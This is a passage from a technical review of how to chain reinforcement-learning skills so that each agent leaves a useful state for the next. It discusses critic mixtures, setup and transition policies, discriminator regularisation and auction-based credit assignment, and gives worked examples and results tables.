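$$R_n(s) = \max_a Q_n(s,a) - \min_a Q_n(s,a)$$

In the mixture, Qₙ has the weight η/Rₙ(s) and Qₙ₊₁ has the weight (1 − η)/Rₙ₊₁(s). The mixture agrees with the sum if these weights are equal, which gives

$$\eta(s) = \frac{R_n(s)}{R_n(s) + R_{n+1}(s)}$$

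The algebra is correct, but the right-hand side depends on s. The proof shows that every state has a suitable ratio, whereas the experiments use one constant ratio for all states.

Two states are enough to show that a constant may not exist. (This counterexample and the rest of the analysis here are not Erskine and Lehnert's.) In state A, the near door is slightly quicker but much worse for the next agent. In state B, it is much quicker and only slightly worse.

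| State and action | Qₙ | Qₙ₊₁ | Sum | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, near door | 10 | 0 | 10 | η |
| A, far door | 8 | 8 | 16 | 1 − η |
| B, near door | 10 | 0 | 10 | η |
| B, far door | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 − η |

The sum favours the far door in A and the near door in B. The formula gives a ratio of 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2 for A and 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8 for B. But rescaling within a state gives the better of two actions a score of 1 and the worse a score of 0, so the mixed scores are the same in both states. The far door wins in both states if the ratio is below 0.5, the near door wins in both if it is above 0.5, and they tie at 0.5. No constant ratio therefore gives the right choice in both states.

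The algorithm that Erskine and Lehnert ran avoids this problem because it rescales over the whole batch rather than within each state, so it divides a critic's values by the same number in A and in B. If both critics' values range from 0 to 10 over the batch, a ratio of 0.5 gives the near door 0.5 and the far door 0.8 in A, and 0.5 and 0.2 in B, which makes both choices correct.

The suitable ratio still varies because it now depends on the two critics' ranges over the batch, which differ between batches and change as the critics learn. Early in training, for example, the successor may never have succeeded from any exit, so its critic's values may all be close together. Rescaling then stretches these small, mostly meaningless differences to the same width as the first critic's range.

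If the aim is to maximise the sum of the two critics, the algorithm can add them without rescaling. It could instead compute the ratio from the two ranges in each batch, but that ratio would only undo the rescaling. The sum is meaningful because all the local rewards lie between 0 and 1. With two subtasks, it is also the correct objective, since the second critic's value in the first room is the discounted value of the exit. The plain sum has no ratio to tune and would have been an informative baseline, but the experiments don't include it.

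### Looking only one agent ahead

With more than two subtasks, the mixture leaves out part of the overall return whatever the ratio. The proof approximates the value of the whole task as the sum of the current and next critics and drops the later ones. Erskine and Lehnert acknowledge that the method will therefore fail if the overall task requires a certain action and the next agent's critic doesn't reflect it.

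In the cake task, the carrying agent can move the knife equally well with either grip. If the robot can also reach both grips equally easily, the grips have the same mixed score at every ratio, so the grasping agent has no reason to choose the handle. The carrying agent does learn from the cutting agent's critic, but it takes over only after the knife has been grasped.

Information can sometimes reach the grasping agent indirectly, through the carrying agent's critic. If the carrying agent learns to put the knife down and pick it up again by the handle, this takes extra time, so its critic assigns a lower value to knives that arrive held by the blade. The grasping agent, which is trained on that critic, then learns to avoid the blade.

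The indirect effect can also work against the overall task. Suppose three agents each receive a reward of −1 per move. From exit a, the second agent can reach a good starting point for the third in 12 moves, and its cooperative training has taught it to make this detour. From exit b, it can reach only a dead end, which takes 4 moves. If the second agent's critic counts only that agent's own moves, it assigns a value of −12 to a and −4 to b. The first agent, trained on this critic, then prefers b, which ruins the task, because the detour that helps the third agent lowers the value of a.

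The maze experiments don't test this weakness because the dead end is always in the next room, and the peg task can't test it because it has only two stages. Each critic could instead estimate the reward from all later subtasks as well as its own, but it would then have to learn about most of the task, which splitting the task was meant to avoid. With a discount factor of 0.95, the last stages would also barely affect its estimate.

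### Related methods and later work

Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, couple a manager to its worker in a similar way. In the usual arrangement, the manager, which sets a new goal every k steps, learns only from the overall reward. When a goal leads to a poor result, it can't tell whether the goal was bad or the worker was not yet able to reach it. Kreidieh and colleagues therefore add the worker's expected return J_w to the manager's own:

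$$J'_m = J_m + \lambda J_w$$

The algorithm calculates how a small change in the goal would change the worker's return and adjusts the manager accordingly. In a task where a simulated four-legged robot collects apples and avoids bombs, the best return, averaged over ten runs, was 4.10 with this adjustment and 3.04 without it.

The weight λ had to be chosen carefully here too. Small values barely changed the overall return, moderate values slowed early learning but led to a better policy, and large values could prevent learning altogether. Kreidieh and colleagues used values from 0.005 to 0.02, depending on the task, and hoped that later methods would adjust the weight during training.

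The coupling discourages the manager from setting goals that the present worker can't reach. A chain has a different problem, which is getting each agent to finish in a state that suits the next. The coupling makes the worker do this only if the overall reward already teaches the manager to set such states as goals.

There seems to be no published method for tuning the cooperative ratio, although related work may use another name for it. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) independently tested the original method as a baseline for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, and it succeeded in 52.8% of attempts. The paper says later agents struggled to learn because earlier ones left them in difficult states, which is the problem the method was designed to solve. This is limited evidence because it is a single figure from a paper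 that presents a competing method.

The same paper describes an approach by Bendikas and colleagues that works in the opposite direction, with the critics of earlier stages helping to train later policies. Each new policy learns to carry out all the stages so far, and the robot uses only the last policy. This removes the hand-offs from the finished system, but each policy has to finish learning before the next can begin.

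*Leave It Better Than Found* (2026) studies a simpler case in which the second agent's policy is fixed, so the value of each state doesn't shift during training as it does when all the agents learn together. In its example, a cleaning robot moves a table to clean under it and may leave the table blocking the path of a second robot that can't move furniture. The first robot's objective therefore includes the second robot's performance from the state it inherits. However, the first robot must be able to predict how the second would perform in any state it might leave, which requires detailed knowledge of the second robot's behaviour, its reward and how it interacts with its surroundings.

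## Making the end of one skill fit the start of the next

Erskine and Lehnert train all the agents in a chain together. Robotics researchers more often start with skills that already work alone, each a policy trained for one subtask, and then fix the transitions between them. They can retrain the successor to handle the states in which the predecessor ends, add another policy between the two skills, or retrain the predecessor to end in states that suit the successor better. Retraining the successor helps when those states are unfamiliar to it, but not when they make its subtask impossible.

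### Training the successor on the states it will receive

The simplest fix is to leave the earlier skill unchanged and train the next one to start where it ends. Nouri and colleagues built their cube-lifting chain this way, starting each skill's training from states saved at the end of the previous skill's successful runs. They moved on to the next skill once the current one had succeeded in at least 95% of test runs in each of three consecutive evaluations.

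A simulator makes it easy to start a run from a saved state, but the software that moves the arm keeps its own target position separately from that state. Unless the researchers reset this target too, the arm could jerk at the start of the run and disrupt the training.

A designer who knows the geometry of the task can skip the saved states. In another experiment by Nouri and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid of four rooms using two skills. GoTo walks to a chosen cell in the current room, and CrossDoor passes through a doorway. Before each crossing, GoTo finishes on the cell in front of the doorway, so CrossDoor trains from that cell, with the agent facing a random direction. GoTo trains from every free cell in a room, including those where CrossDoor finishes.

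On ten layouts that the agents had not seen in training, the chain reached the goal in 55.5% of runs, compared with 2% for a single agent with five times as much training. The chain's success rate was still lower than its individual skills would suggest. Training of each skill stopped at a success rate of about 95%, and even a goal in the diagonally opposite room needs only five skills in a row, which should succeed about 77% of the time. The unfamiliar layouts, rather than the hand-offs, may account for some of the shortfall.

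Training the successor this way cannot correct a greedy predecessor. When Nouri and colleagues extended the cube chain to stacking, they trained the new Place skill from the exit states of the frozen Lift skill. Place succeeded in 322 of the 385 runs that reached it. It could adapt to Lift's grips, but it could not change how Lift held the cube.

### Why the range of start states can keep growing

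*Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem that gets worse as the chain gets longer. If the successor learns to start from more varied states, it may also finish in more varied states, and the next agent then has to cope with an even wider range. For example, a robot assembling furniture can knock loose parts around the table, and the next agent has to start with the parts where they landed.

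A simple model (not Lee and colleagues') shows when this happens. Let wₙ be the spread of agent n's exit states, say in centimetres. Each agent passes on a share a of the spread it receives and adds b of its own:

$$w_{n+1} = a\,w_n + b$$

With b = 1 and a first spread of 1 cm, the result depends heavily on a:

| Share passed on | After 1 agent | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
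| 0.5 | 1 cm | 1.5 cm | 1.9 cm | 2.0 cm |
| 1 | 1 cm | 2 cm | 4 cm | 8 cm |
| 1.5 | 1 cm | 2.5 cm | 8.1 cm | 49 cm |

A skill that always ends in the same place, like GoTo, has a share close to zero because it removes any variation in the starting position. For a loose table leg that a skill does not touch, the share is 1, and every accidental knock adds to the spread. The spread may therefore grow in cluttered tasks with many stages, but it does not have to.

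Lee and colleagues trained a simulated arm to assemble a chair in four stages. They compared their own method with policy sequencing, a 2018 approach that adapts each policy to its predecessor's exit states, as Nouri and colleagues' procedure does. With policy sequencing, the third policy's exit states spread out as it learned to handle more starting states, and the fourth policy failed to learn its subtask. The arm returned to the same resting pose after each stage, so the variation probably came from the furniture parts rather than the arm.

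### Adding a policy between two skills

If both skills must stay unchanged, the designer can train a third policy to carry the robot from the end of the first to a good start for the second. In *Composing Complex Skills by Learning Transition Policies*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced a way to do this without writing a reward by hand. A reward for the next skill's success would come only after the transition and would not indicate which movements had helped, so they train a proximity predictor, P(s), to estimate how close a state is to a suitable start for the next skill.

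In *Learning Setup Policies*, Tidd, Hudson and colleagues (2021) explain that the predictor learns from a store of successes and a store of failures, and that the transition policy's reward at each step is the increase in the predictor's estimate, P(s′) − P(s). This is the shaping reward described earlier, with P as the potential and no discounting, so it works as a pseudo-reward for the exit state.

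A transition policy can help after a skill ends in a bad state only if the robot can still get out of that state, so it did not help in the dead ends of Erskine and Lehnert's mazes.

Choosing the right moment to switch is sometimes enough to connect two skills, but only if the first passes through some state from which the second can start. In *Learning Visuo-Motor Behaviours for Robot Locomotion Over Difficult Terrain*, Tidd (2023) trained a simulated two-legged robot to cross a random sequence of obstacles, using a learned estimate of when it was safe to change policies. The robot completed 71.4% of sequences, but only 0.7% when it used policies whose training had not made their states overlap.

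### Setup policies

Tidd and colleagues studied a case with almost no such overlap. A simulated robot has to walk up to a block 50 cm high and jump over it with both feet, but its walking policy doesn't bring it into a position from which the jumping policy works. The researchers kept both policies fixed and trained a setup policy to act between them. The setup policy controls the joints and also determines when to switch to the jumping policy. It begins as a copy of the walking policy, so at first the robot keeps walking towards the block.

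Although the jumping policy no longer changes, its value function, V, is an unreliable exit value for the setup policy. The jumping policy learned V only from states it had visited, so V is a guess for a robot in mid-stride, and such guesses tend to be too high. Training the setup policy to maximise V would favour the states with the largest overestimates.

To find out where V is unreliable, Tidd and colleagues check whether its successive estimates agree. The prediction error at each step is

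$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where r_t is the reward that the jumping policy received in its own training for such a step. If V is accurate and the robot moves as the jumping policy would move it, δ should be close to zero. The setup policy's reward is

$$\hat{r}_t = \left(1 - \min(\alpha\,\delta_t^2,\ 1)\right)\cdot \beta V(s_t)$$

with α = 0.15 and β = 0.01. The factor β only changes the scale. The bracket is 1 if there is no error and falls to 0 once the error reaches about 2.6 in either direction.

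The table shows four invented cases, with r = 1.5 and γ = 0.99. The plain reward is βV without the bracket.

| State | V now | V next | Error | Plain reward | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Rather unfamiliar | 150 | 148 | −2.0 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Very unfamiliar | 150 | 140 | −9.9 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, with consistent estimates | 150 | 150 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

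The plain reward is higher for all three unfamiliar states than for the familiar one. The weighted reward corrects this in the second and third rows, but not in the fourth. There V is too high both before and after the step, and the two estimates happen to agree, so the error is zero. A small error means only that the estimates are consistent, and consistent estimates can still be wrong. Squaring the error also has a drawback, because a step that turns out much better than V predicted loses its reward, as does one that turns out much worse.

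The setup policy also needs an incentive to hand over. If its reward stopped at the hand-off, it could get more reward by staying in a state with a high value than by letting the jump begin. Tidd and colleagues therefore keep calculating the reward while the jumping policy acts, and add it to the setup policy's last reward. The setup policy then learns from how the jump went as well as from V's prediction.

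They tested the robot on 100 runs towards the block for each method:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One policy for walking and jumping | 0% |
| Direct switch from walking to jumping | 1.5% |
| Learned moment to switch | 0% |
| Transition policy | 51.3% |
| Setup policy that did not start from the walking policy | 38.8% |
| Setup policy with no reward after the hand-off | 12.3% |
| Full setup policy | 82.2% |

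In a separate comparison of rewards, with three training runs for each, the average success rate was 63.9% with the plain value and 78.7% with the weighted one, a gain of about 15 percentage points. The reward after the hand-off made a much larger difference, about 70 points, so in this task learning from the successor's results mattered more than refining the prediction of them. The transition policy also needed about three times as many training episodes as the setup policy, although Tidd and colleagues tested their own version of this rival method.

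They then trained setup policies for four more kinds of terrain: gaps, hurdles, stairs and stepping stones. In 1,000 runs over all five kinds in random order, the robot finished 71.2% of the time with setup policies and 1.9% without them. Almost all of the gain came from the jump, where failures fell from 782 to 36. On sequences without the jump, success rose only from 68.2% to 76.7%.

The policies for the other terrains move the robot much as it moves when walking, so a direct switch usually worked. At hurdles, the robot failed slightly more often with setup policies (51 times) than without them (41). Tidd and colleagues suggest that switching early gave it more time to correct its line before the next obstacle. An extra policy is therefore most useful where the end of one skill and the start of the next have little in common.

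Adding a policy also adds a hand-off. Tidd and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to states that the robot did not meet when it trained on one terrain at a time, such as arriving from another obstacle at a different point in its stride. Earlier setup policies, trained from a narrower range of starting states, did poorly on mixed terrain. All these results come from simulation, with a detector that always identified the terrain ahead correctly.

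### Keeping the predecessor's exits close to good starts

Instead of teaching each successor to handle an ever wider range of states, one can train its predecessor to keep that range small. Lee and colleagues' terminal state regularisation (2021) does this with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell two groups of states apart. For each hand-off, one group contains the starts from which the successor has succeeded, and the other contains the states in which the predecessor has finished. The discriminator D should output 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, so training minimises

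$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{good starts}}\left[(D(s)-1)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{exits}}\left[D(s)^2\right]$$

When the predecessor completes its subtask, it receives an extra reward equal to the discriminator D's output for its exit state, multiplied by a fixed weight. As both policies keep learning, the successor extends the range of starting states it can handle, the predecessor shifts its exit states towards that range, and the algorithm updates the discriminator with the new states.

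What does D actually measure? (The following calculation is not Lee and colleagues'.) If a state has density p_I among the good starts and p_β among the exits, the loss is lowest at

$$D(s) = \frac{p_I(s)}{p_I(s)+p_\beta(s)}$$

Suppose the successor practises only from its predecessor's exits. Let q(s) be its chance of success from state s, and q̄ its average chance. Then p_I(s) = p_β(s) q(s)/q̄, which gives

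$$D(s) = \frac{q(s)}{q(s)+\bar{q}}$$

An exit state with a better chance of success gets a higher score. If two exit states are equally common and the successor succeeds 90% of the time from one and 30% of the time from the other, the average success rate is 60%, and the scores are 0.60 and 0.33. In practice, the good starts also include some chosen by the designer, so the score partly depends on how closely an exit state resembles those.

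The score measures only whether the next agent succeeds, not how many moves it takes. In Dietterich's two-room maze, a trained agent can reach the goal from either door, so both doors score 0.5 and the robot keeps using the nearer one even if the other would save moves. Like Erskine and Lehnert's mixture of critics, the score also takes into account only one agent ahead.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a table with four legs and on the four-stage chair. They started from policies trained on separate subtasks with the help of 200 demonstrations per part. Average progress counts 0.25 for each stage completed:

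| Method | Table: progress | Table: finished | Chair: progress | Chair: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy sequencing | 0.63 | 59% | 0.77 | 0% |
| With terminal state regularisation | 0.90 | 87% | 0.89 | 56% |

The best single policy for the whole task averaged a progress of only 0.21 on the table and 0.22 on the chair. The comparison with policy sequencing is fair, because both methods used 200 million steps and differ mainly in the discriminator. However, two of the reported figures cannot both be right. A robot that never finishes the chair can average at most 0.75, so an average progress of 0.77 means policy sequencing finished it at least 8% of the time. The improvement would still be large with the error corrected.

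### Passing the goal backwards through the chain

In *Sequential Dexterity*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) aimed to influence agents earlier in the sequence as well as the immediate predecessor. Their robot hand searches a box of 72 toy blocks for the right one, turns it, grasps it and inserts it into a structure. Insertion is easier if the block's studs face up when the hand grasps it. But the local reward for grasping depends on getting the fingers to the block and holding it, whichever way the studs point.

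The method goes through the chain in both directions. On the forward pass, each policy learns its subtask from its predecessor's successful exit states. On the backward pass, the method trains a transition feasibility function Fⁱ for each policy i except the first. This function predicts the total reward that policy i will earn from the state it receives, by minimising

$$\left\lVert F^i(s_{[T-10:T]}) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} r_t\right] \right\rVert_2$$

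Its input is the last ten steps of the predecessor's run, because a single observation may not reveal whether the block is still moving. The predecessor then trains on the combined reward

$$R'^{\,i-1} = \lambda_1 R^{i-1} + \lambda_2 F^i$$

where R is its original reward and the two λs set the balance.

The backward pass starts at the end of the chain:

1. Run Insert from Grasp's exit states, and train F for Insert on the results.
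2. Retrain Grasp with this function as part of its reward.
3. Run the new Grasp from Orient's exit states, and train F for Grasp.
4. Retrain Orient with this function, then treat Search in the same way.

This follows the backward order of the earlier proof of hierarchical optimality. In that order, the later agents need realistic states to practise from before the earlier agents have their final policies, and the forward pass provides these states. The algorithm can repeat both passes for several rounds.

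### Whether the goal reaches earlier agents

Chen and colleagues state that their method carries the goal of the whole task back to every earlier policy. Insert's results clearly affect Grasp, whose reward includes a prediction of them. Whether they also affect Orient depends on whether the reward that F predicts for Grasp includes the score Grasp now receives for finishing in states from which Insert does well. The equations don't make this clear.

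Suppose, for example, that Grasp earns 5 from its original reward no matter how the block lies, and Insert then earns 10 if the studs face up and 2 if they face sideways. Both λs are 1, and the feasibility score counts once per run.

| How Orient leaves the block | F for Grasp, original reward only | F for Grasp, combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Studs up | 5 | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| Studs sideways | 5 | 5 + 2 = 7 |

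The combined reward gives Orient an incentive to turn the studs up, but the original reward alone does so only if the retrained Grasp earns less from sideways blocks, perhaps because it has to turn them first.

One piece of evidence suggests that information about insertion reaches Orient, two stages earlier. Chen and colleagues plotted the block positions that receive a high score from F for Grasp, the function that trains Orient, and these mostly had the studs facing up. The discriminator from terminal state regularisation accepted many positions with the studs facing sideways. The plot does not show how much the whole task gained, however. Measuring that would take a test in which Grasp learns from Insert's results while Orient learns only from Grasp's original reward, and none of the reported ablations does this.

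The reported success rates, averaged over all test objects in simulation, are:

| Method | Building with blocks | Positioning a tool |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end training | 0% | 11% |
| Successor's ordinary value function | 8% | not reported |
| Policy sequencing | 16% | 32% |
| Terminal state regularisation | 19% | 37% |
| Feasibility function, last state only | 38% | 57% |
| Feasibility function, last ten steps | 46% | 60% |

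The tool task has only two stages, grasping and turning, so its improvement from 37% to 60% cannot come from reaching further back. In the block task, the longer history added eight points, and extending it to 15 steps did not help further. The low result for the ordinary value function fits Tidd and colleagues' concern about unfamiliar states. The feasibility function is trained on the rewards the successor received when it started from the states where its predecessor actually ended, which are the states where accurate values matter.

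Part of the lead may come from also using the feasibility functions to choose policies during execution. The robot checks them from the last stage backwards and runs the first policy whose score passes a threshold, so it can repeat a failed stage or skip one that is already complete. Allowing up to three such switches raised success by more than 30 points. If the other methods could not recover this way in simulation, the table overstates the benefit of better exits.

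In the real-world trials, every method could switch up to ten times, and a scripted push completed each insertion. The robot placed one kind of block in 12 of 20 attempts, compared with 3 of 15 for terminal state regularisation, and stacked two blocks in 5 of 15 attempts, compared with 0 of 13. The advantage therefore seems to hold when all methods can retry, although the samples are small.

### Joint training and steering during execution

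More recent work combines these repairs or avoids retraining. *Learning to Ball* (2025) trains simulated basketball players to move smoothly from one skill to the next. There is no obvious hand-off state between dribbling and shooting, so the method adds a policy for gathering the ball and trains it together with the dribbling and shooting policies. For catching and then shooting, it trains the two policies together with no policy in between. Joint training lets the skills adapt to each other, but the designer must be able to change all of them.

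Tamura, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillWeave*, leave every policy unchanged and steer the predecessor's last movements while the robot is working. Their policies learn from human demonstrations and can propose several different short sequences of movements for the same situation. Near the end of a subtask, the robot repeats this procedure:

1. Sample several sequences from the current policy.
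2. Predict the state in which each would end.
3. Carry out the sequence whose end state is closest to the successor's demonstrated starts.

The measure of closeness is the average distance to the K nearest of those starts:

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s' \in \text{K nearest starts}} \lVert s - s' \rVert$$

The successor takes over once this distance falls below a threshold. A time limit stops the robot from adjusting its position forever.

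Tamura and colleagues tested the method on a real arm with a 16-joint hand, with 20 runs per task. The expected rate in the table is the product of the skills' standalone success rates:

| Task | Expected | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a cube in the hand | 49% | 10% | 45% |
| Unscrew a nut and store it | 19% | 0% | 15% |
| Open and place a kettle | 22% | 5% | 20% |

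Across all three tasks, steering raised the number of successes from 3 to 16 in 60 runs. That difference is too large to attribute to luck, though the nut task alone, with three successes against none, would be weak evidence. With steering, the chains succeeded at close to their expected rates, so most of the remaining failures come from the skills themselves. For example, the robot placed the nut in its container in only 30% of standalone attempts.

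Steering is well suited to unfamiliar starts, because it brings the robot back to states like those in the successor's training. It is less suited to greed, partly because the distance measures only the position of the arm, wrist and fingers. A knife held by the blade could score as well as one held by the handle if the hand had the same shape. The robot can also choose only among movements the predecessor already proposes. If they all end with the robot gripping the blade, steering cannot produce a grip on the handle, and the designer has to change how the predecessor learns.

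## Paying an agent for the state it hands over

The remedies described so far change an agent's reward or its training so that it takes its successor into account. Another approach leaves every agent selfish but makes each one pay its predecessor for the state it receives. An agent then earns more by finishing in a state that the next agent can use.

Suppose a robot can grasp a knife by the blade (state A) at a cost of 1, or by the handle (state B) at a cost of 2. The next agent earns 8 for cutting the cake. If it receives the knife by the blade, it must first spend 5 on putting the knife down and picking it up again, so A is worth only 3 to it. It pays what each state is worth:

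| Exit state | Cost to produce | Sale price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, held by the blade | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B, held by the handle | 2 | 8 | 6 |

An agent chooses A if it minimises its own cost and B if it maximises its profit. The whole task earns 8 − 5 − 1 = 2 through A and 8 − 2 = 6 through B, so the agent's more profitable choice is also better overall. The price is an estimate of the exit value.

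The payments don't change the overall return, because one agent's income is another's expense. An agent that buys state s at price p(s) and sells s′ at price p(s′) gains γp(s′) − p(s) on top of its ordinary reward. This is the shaping reward described earlier, with the price as the potential. The designer no longer has to supply the potential, but something has to make buyers offer prices close to the true values, because a buyer with no competition could offer 1 for either grip.

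### The bucket brigade and the Hayek machine

In 1985, Holland proposed the bucket brigade, a way to assign credit within a program made of many simple rules. The rules bid for the right to act, and each winner pays its bid to the winners from the previous step. In Holland's version, a rule bids a share of its wealth, so a reward at the end of a sequence raises the last rule's next bid, which enriches the rule before it. Over many runs, the money reaches the rules that began the sequence.

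The scheme had two weaknesses. Several rules could post messages on a shared board at once, so a rule could collect money without having caused the good result, and the scheme did not guarantee that the total amount of money stayed the same. Schmidhuber added that guarantee in the late 1980s. Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996) introduced the Hayek machine, which also enforced property rights. One agent at a time owns the current state, and only the owner can sell it. Agents that run out of money are removed, and a new agent can establish itself only if it does better than its direct competitors. Starting with no knowledge of the task, the machine learned to copy stacks of simulated blocks, a harder problem than earlier learning programs had solved in that setting.

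Baum also noticed that an agent's best bid equals the optimal value of letting it act. But nobody had proved that agents adjusting their bids in these markets would reach the best policy for the whole task, as Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) point out in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*.

### An auction in which honest bids are best

In Chang and colleagues' system, each agent has one fixed way of changing the state and learns only how much to bid. At every step, all the agents bid for the current state. The highest bidder wins, pays the second-highest bid, changes the state and puts the result up for auction. If b¹(s) and b²(s) are the highest and second-highest bids for state s, the winner's profit is

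$$U = r + \gamma\, b^{1}(s') - b^{2}(s)$$

The losers earn nothing. Because each agent's way of acting is fixed, the two grips in the knife example would belong to two different agents. Winning is worth 3 − 1 = 2 to the blade-grasping agent and 8 − 2 = 6 to the handle-grasping agent, so the second can outbid the first. The market only selects among fixed policies. To change how a single agent grasps, the designer would also have to train its movements on its profit.

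The second-price rule, known as a Vickrey auction, gives agents a reason to bid honestly. Suppose winning is worth 6 to the handle-grasping agent. If the highest rival bid is 4, any bid above 4 wins at a price of 4 and makes a profit of 2, while a bid of 3.5 loses the auction and earns nothing. If the highest rival bid is 7, a bid of 7.5 wins at a price of 7, for a loss of 1. The agent's bid determines whether it wins but not the price it pays, so bidding 6 is best whatever its rivals do.

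It remains to show that what winning is worth to an agent equals the optimal value of its action. At the last step there is nothing left to sell, so winning is worth the reward, and honest agents bid that. One step earlier, winning is worth the reward plus the discounted highest bid at the last step:

$$r(s,i) + \gamma \max_k Q^*(s',k) = Q^*(s,i)$$

Here i is the agent acting now, k ranges over the agents that could act next, and Q\* is the return when the best agent acts at every later step. The same argument applies to each earlier step, much as the proof of hierarchical optimality worked backwards from the last agent. The highest bidder is therefore always the agent that should act.

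These bids form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its own bid while the others keep theirs. If the task has a fixed number of steps, this is also the only equilibrium left after one repeatedly removes every strategy for which some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better.

### Why the agents need duplicates

The winner pays the second-highest bid, but the formula credits the previous agent with the highest. Suppose one buyer can cut cakes, and another can only pass the knife to a person, which is worth 3 with either grip. Honest bids for a knife held by the handle are then 8 and 3. Chang and colleagues compare three payment rules:

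| Rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | its own bid | its buyer's bid |
| Vickrey | second-highest bid: 3 | highest bid: 8 |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | second-highest bid: 3 | second-highest bid: 3 |

Under the Vickrey rule, somebody outside the market has to provide the missing 5. The rule also lets a winner bid more than the state is worth to it without paying more. In an example from the paper, a state is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins, pays nothing and makes a profit of 1. The second could win only by paying 100, so neither has a reason to change its bid. The agent that values the state less therefore acts, and the seller receives 100 for a state worth at most 2. Chang and colleagues call such inflated prices market bubbles.

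The credit-conserving rule needs no outside money, but the price can fall below the state's value. A knife held by the handle now sells for 3, the same price as one held by the blade, which both buyers value at 3. The grasping agent makes a profit of 2 from the blade and 1 from the handle, so it chooses the blade again.

Chang and colleagues solve both problems by giving every agent a duplicate. Two copies of the cake-cutting agent both bid 8, so the highest and second-highest bids are equal and the handle grip sells for its full value. An agent that bids far above a state's value also risks paying its duplicate's bid.

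The theorem thus depends on exact duplicates, and it assumes that agents can tell which state is for sale and know what winning it is worth. It also assumes that each agent cares only about the present transaction, although an agent that acts repeatedly might accept a loss now to influence later prices. Even under these assumptions, the theorem shows only that the right bids are stable once the agents make them. Chang and colleagues leave open whether agents will learn to make those bids.

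### What the simulations showed

The simplest test had one decision with four possible actions, worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The duplicated agents learned bids closer to these values than single agents did under either first-price or second-price rules. The researchers left out some bidders at random in each round so that every agent sometimes won and could learn what winning was worth.

A second test placed the agents in a row of six states, with a reward of 0.8 for reaching the right-hand end within 20 steps. One kind of agent moved left and the other right. Without duplicates, bids under both the bucket-brigade and credit-conserving rules fell almost to zero, and no market found the best policy. The market that combined duplicates with the credit-conserving rule learned fastest. Under the ordinary Vickrey rule, duplicates did not remove the bubbles, and the left-moving agent outbid the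 right-moving one. Even two copies of an agent rarely bid the same amount, because agents draw each bid at random from a learned distribution.

The third test shows how a low price can make a good move less attractive. In state 1, the first agent earns 0.5 and moves to state 0, while the second earns 0.3 and stays. In state 0, the second agent earns 0.5 by moving back to state 1, but the first would enter a trap with endless penalties. The agents should therefore alternate between the two states. Without duplicates, the first agent bids 0 in state 0. Under the credit-conserving rule, this bid becomes the price, even though the second agent can earn 0.5 there.

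If we ignore discounting, moving to state 0 is therefore worth only 0.5 to the first agent. The second agent can stay in state 1 and sell that state to itself at the first agent's bid of 0.5, which makes winning worth 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so it wins every time and the agents stay in state 1 forever. A greedy rule that compared 0.5 with 0.3 would pick the right agent in state 1. With duplicates, state 0 sells for more and the agents learn a better policy.

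Two larger experiments used the credit-conserving rule with duplicates. In one, the agents used ready-made skills to open a door and reach a green or blue square. The market learned to reach the green square in fewer steps than a single controller choosing among the same skills, and it adapted much faster when the reward moved to the blue square. In the other, six image-editing agents had to undo a rotation and a shift so that a fixed classifier could recognise a handwritten digit. They earned an average return of 0.933 out of 1, but the paper reports no other method's result for comparison. Neither experiment gave a skill both an easy way to finish in a bad state and a harder way to finish in a good one, so they are better evidence that the market can choose the next skill than that it can prevent greed.

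### A market that selects its agents

Two systems from 2026 apply these ideas to language models, which carry out steps of a task by reading and writing text. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, June 2026) revives the bucket brigade together with Baum's bankruptcies. Its agents all use the same unchanging language model and differ only in their written instructions, which state when an agent may act and what it should do. Most agents can do only part of the task, such as planning a solution or using one search tool.

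The highest eligible bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Agents also pay a regular rent. The system removes agents that run out of money, writes corrected versions of some of them, and makes slightly altered copies of the richest agents.

No agent ever changes its bid. A new agent bids slightly more than the strongest rival it first meets, so it wins at least one auction. An agent that bids more than it can earn goes bankrupt. If an agent bids too little, a similar newcomer can outbid it and still profit. Qi and colleagues prove that, if conditions stay the same and good newcomers keep arriving, the highest surviving bid ends up at or below the best agent's value, and the gap is no larger than the most by which any newcomer outbids its rivals. They also tried bids chosen by the language model and bids proportional to wealth, but fixed bids worked best.

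The main results are:

| Task | Agent market | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 57.0% | 51.9%, one agent doing the whole task |
| Financial research | 60.0% | 50.0%, agents that debate |
| Scientific research | 8.5% on average, 20.0% at best | 1.8% on average, 5.0% at best, self-improving agents |
| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1, one agent doing the whole task |
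| Data-transfer cost (lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 at best | 930, evolutionary coding agent |

The 57.0% result in mathematics overstates the market's typical performance because it comes from the best run. The average was 43.9%, below the single agent's 51.9%. The market still improved greatly on its starting point of 15.9%, and each of its agents could write only short answers.

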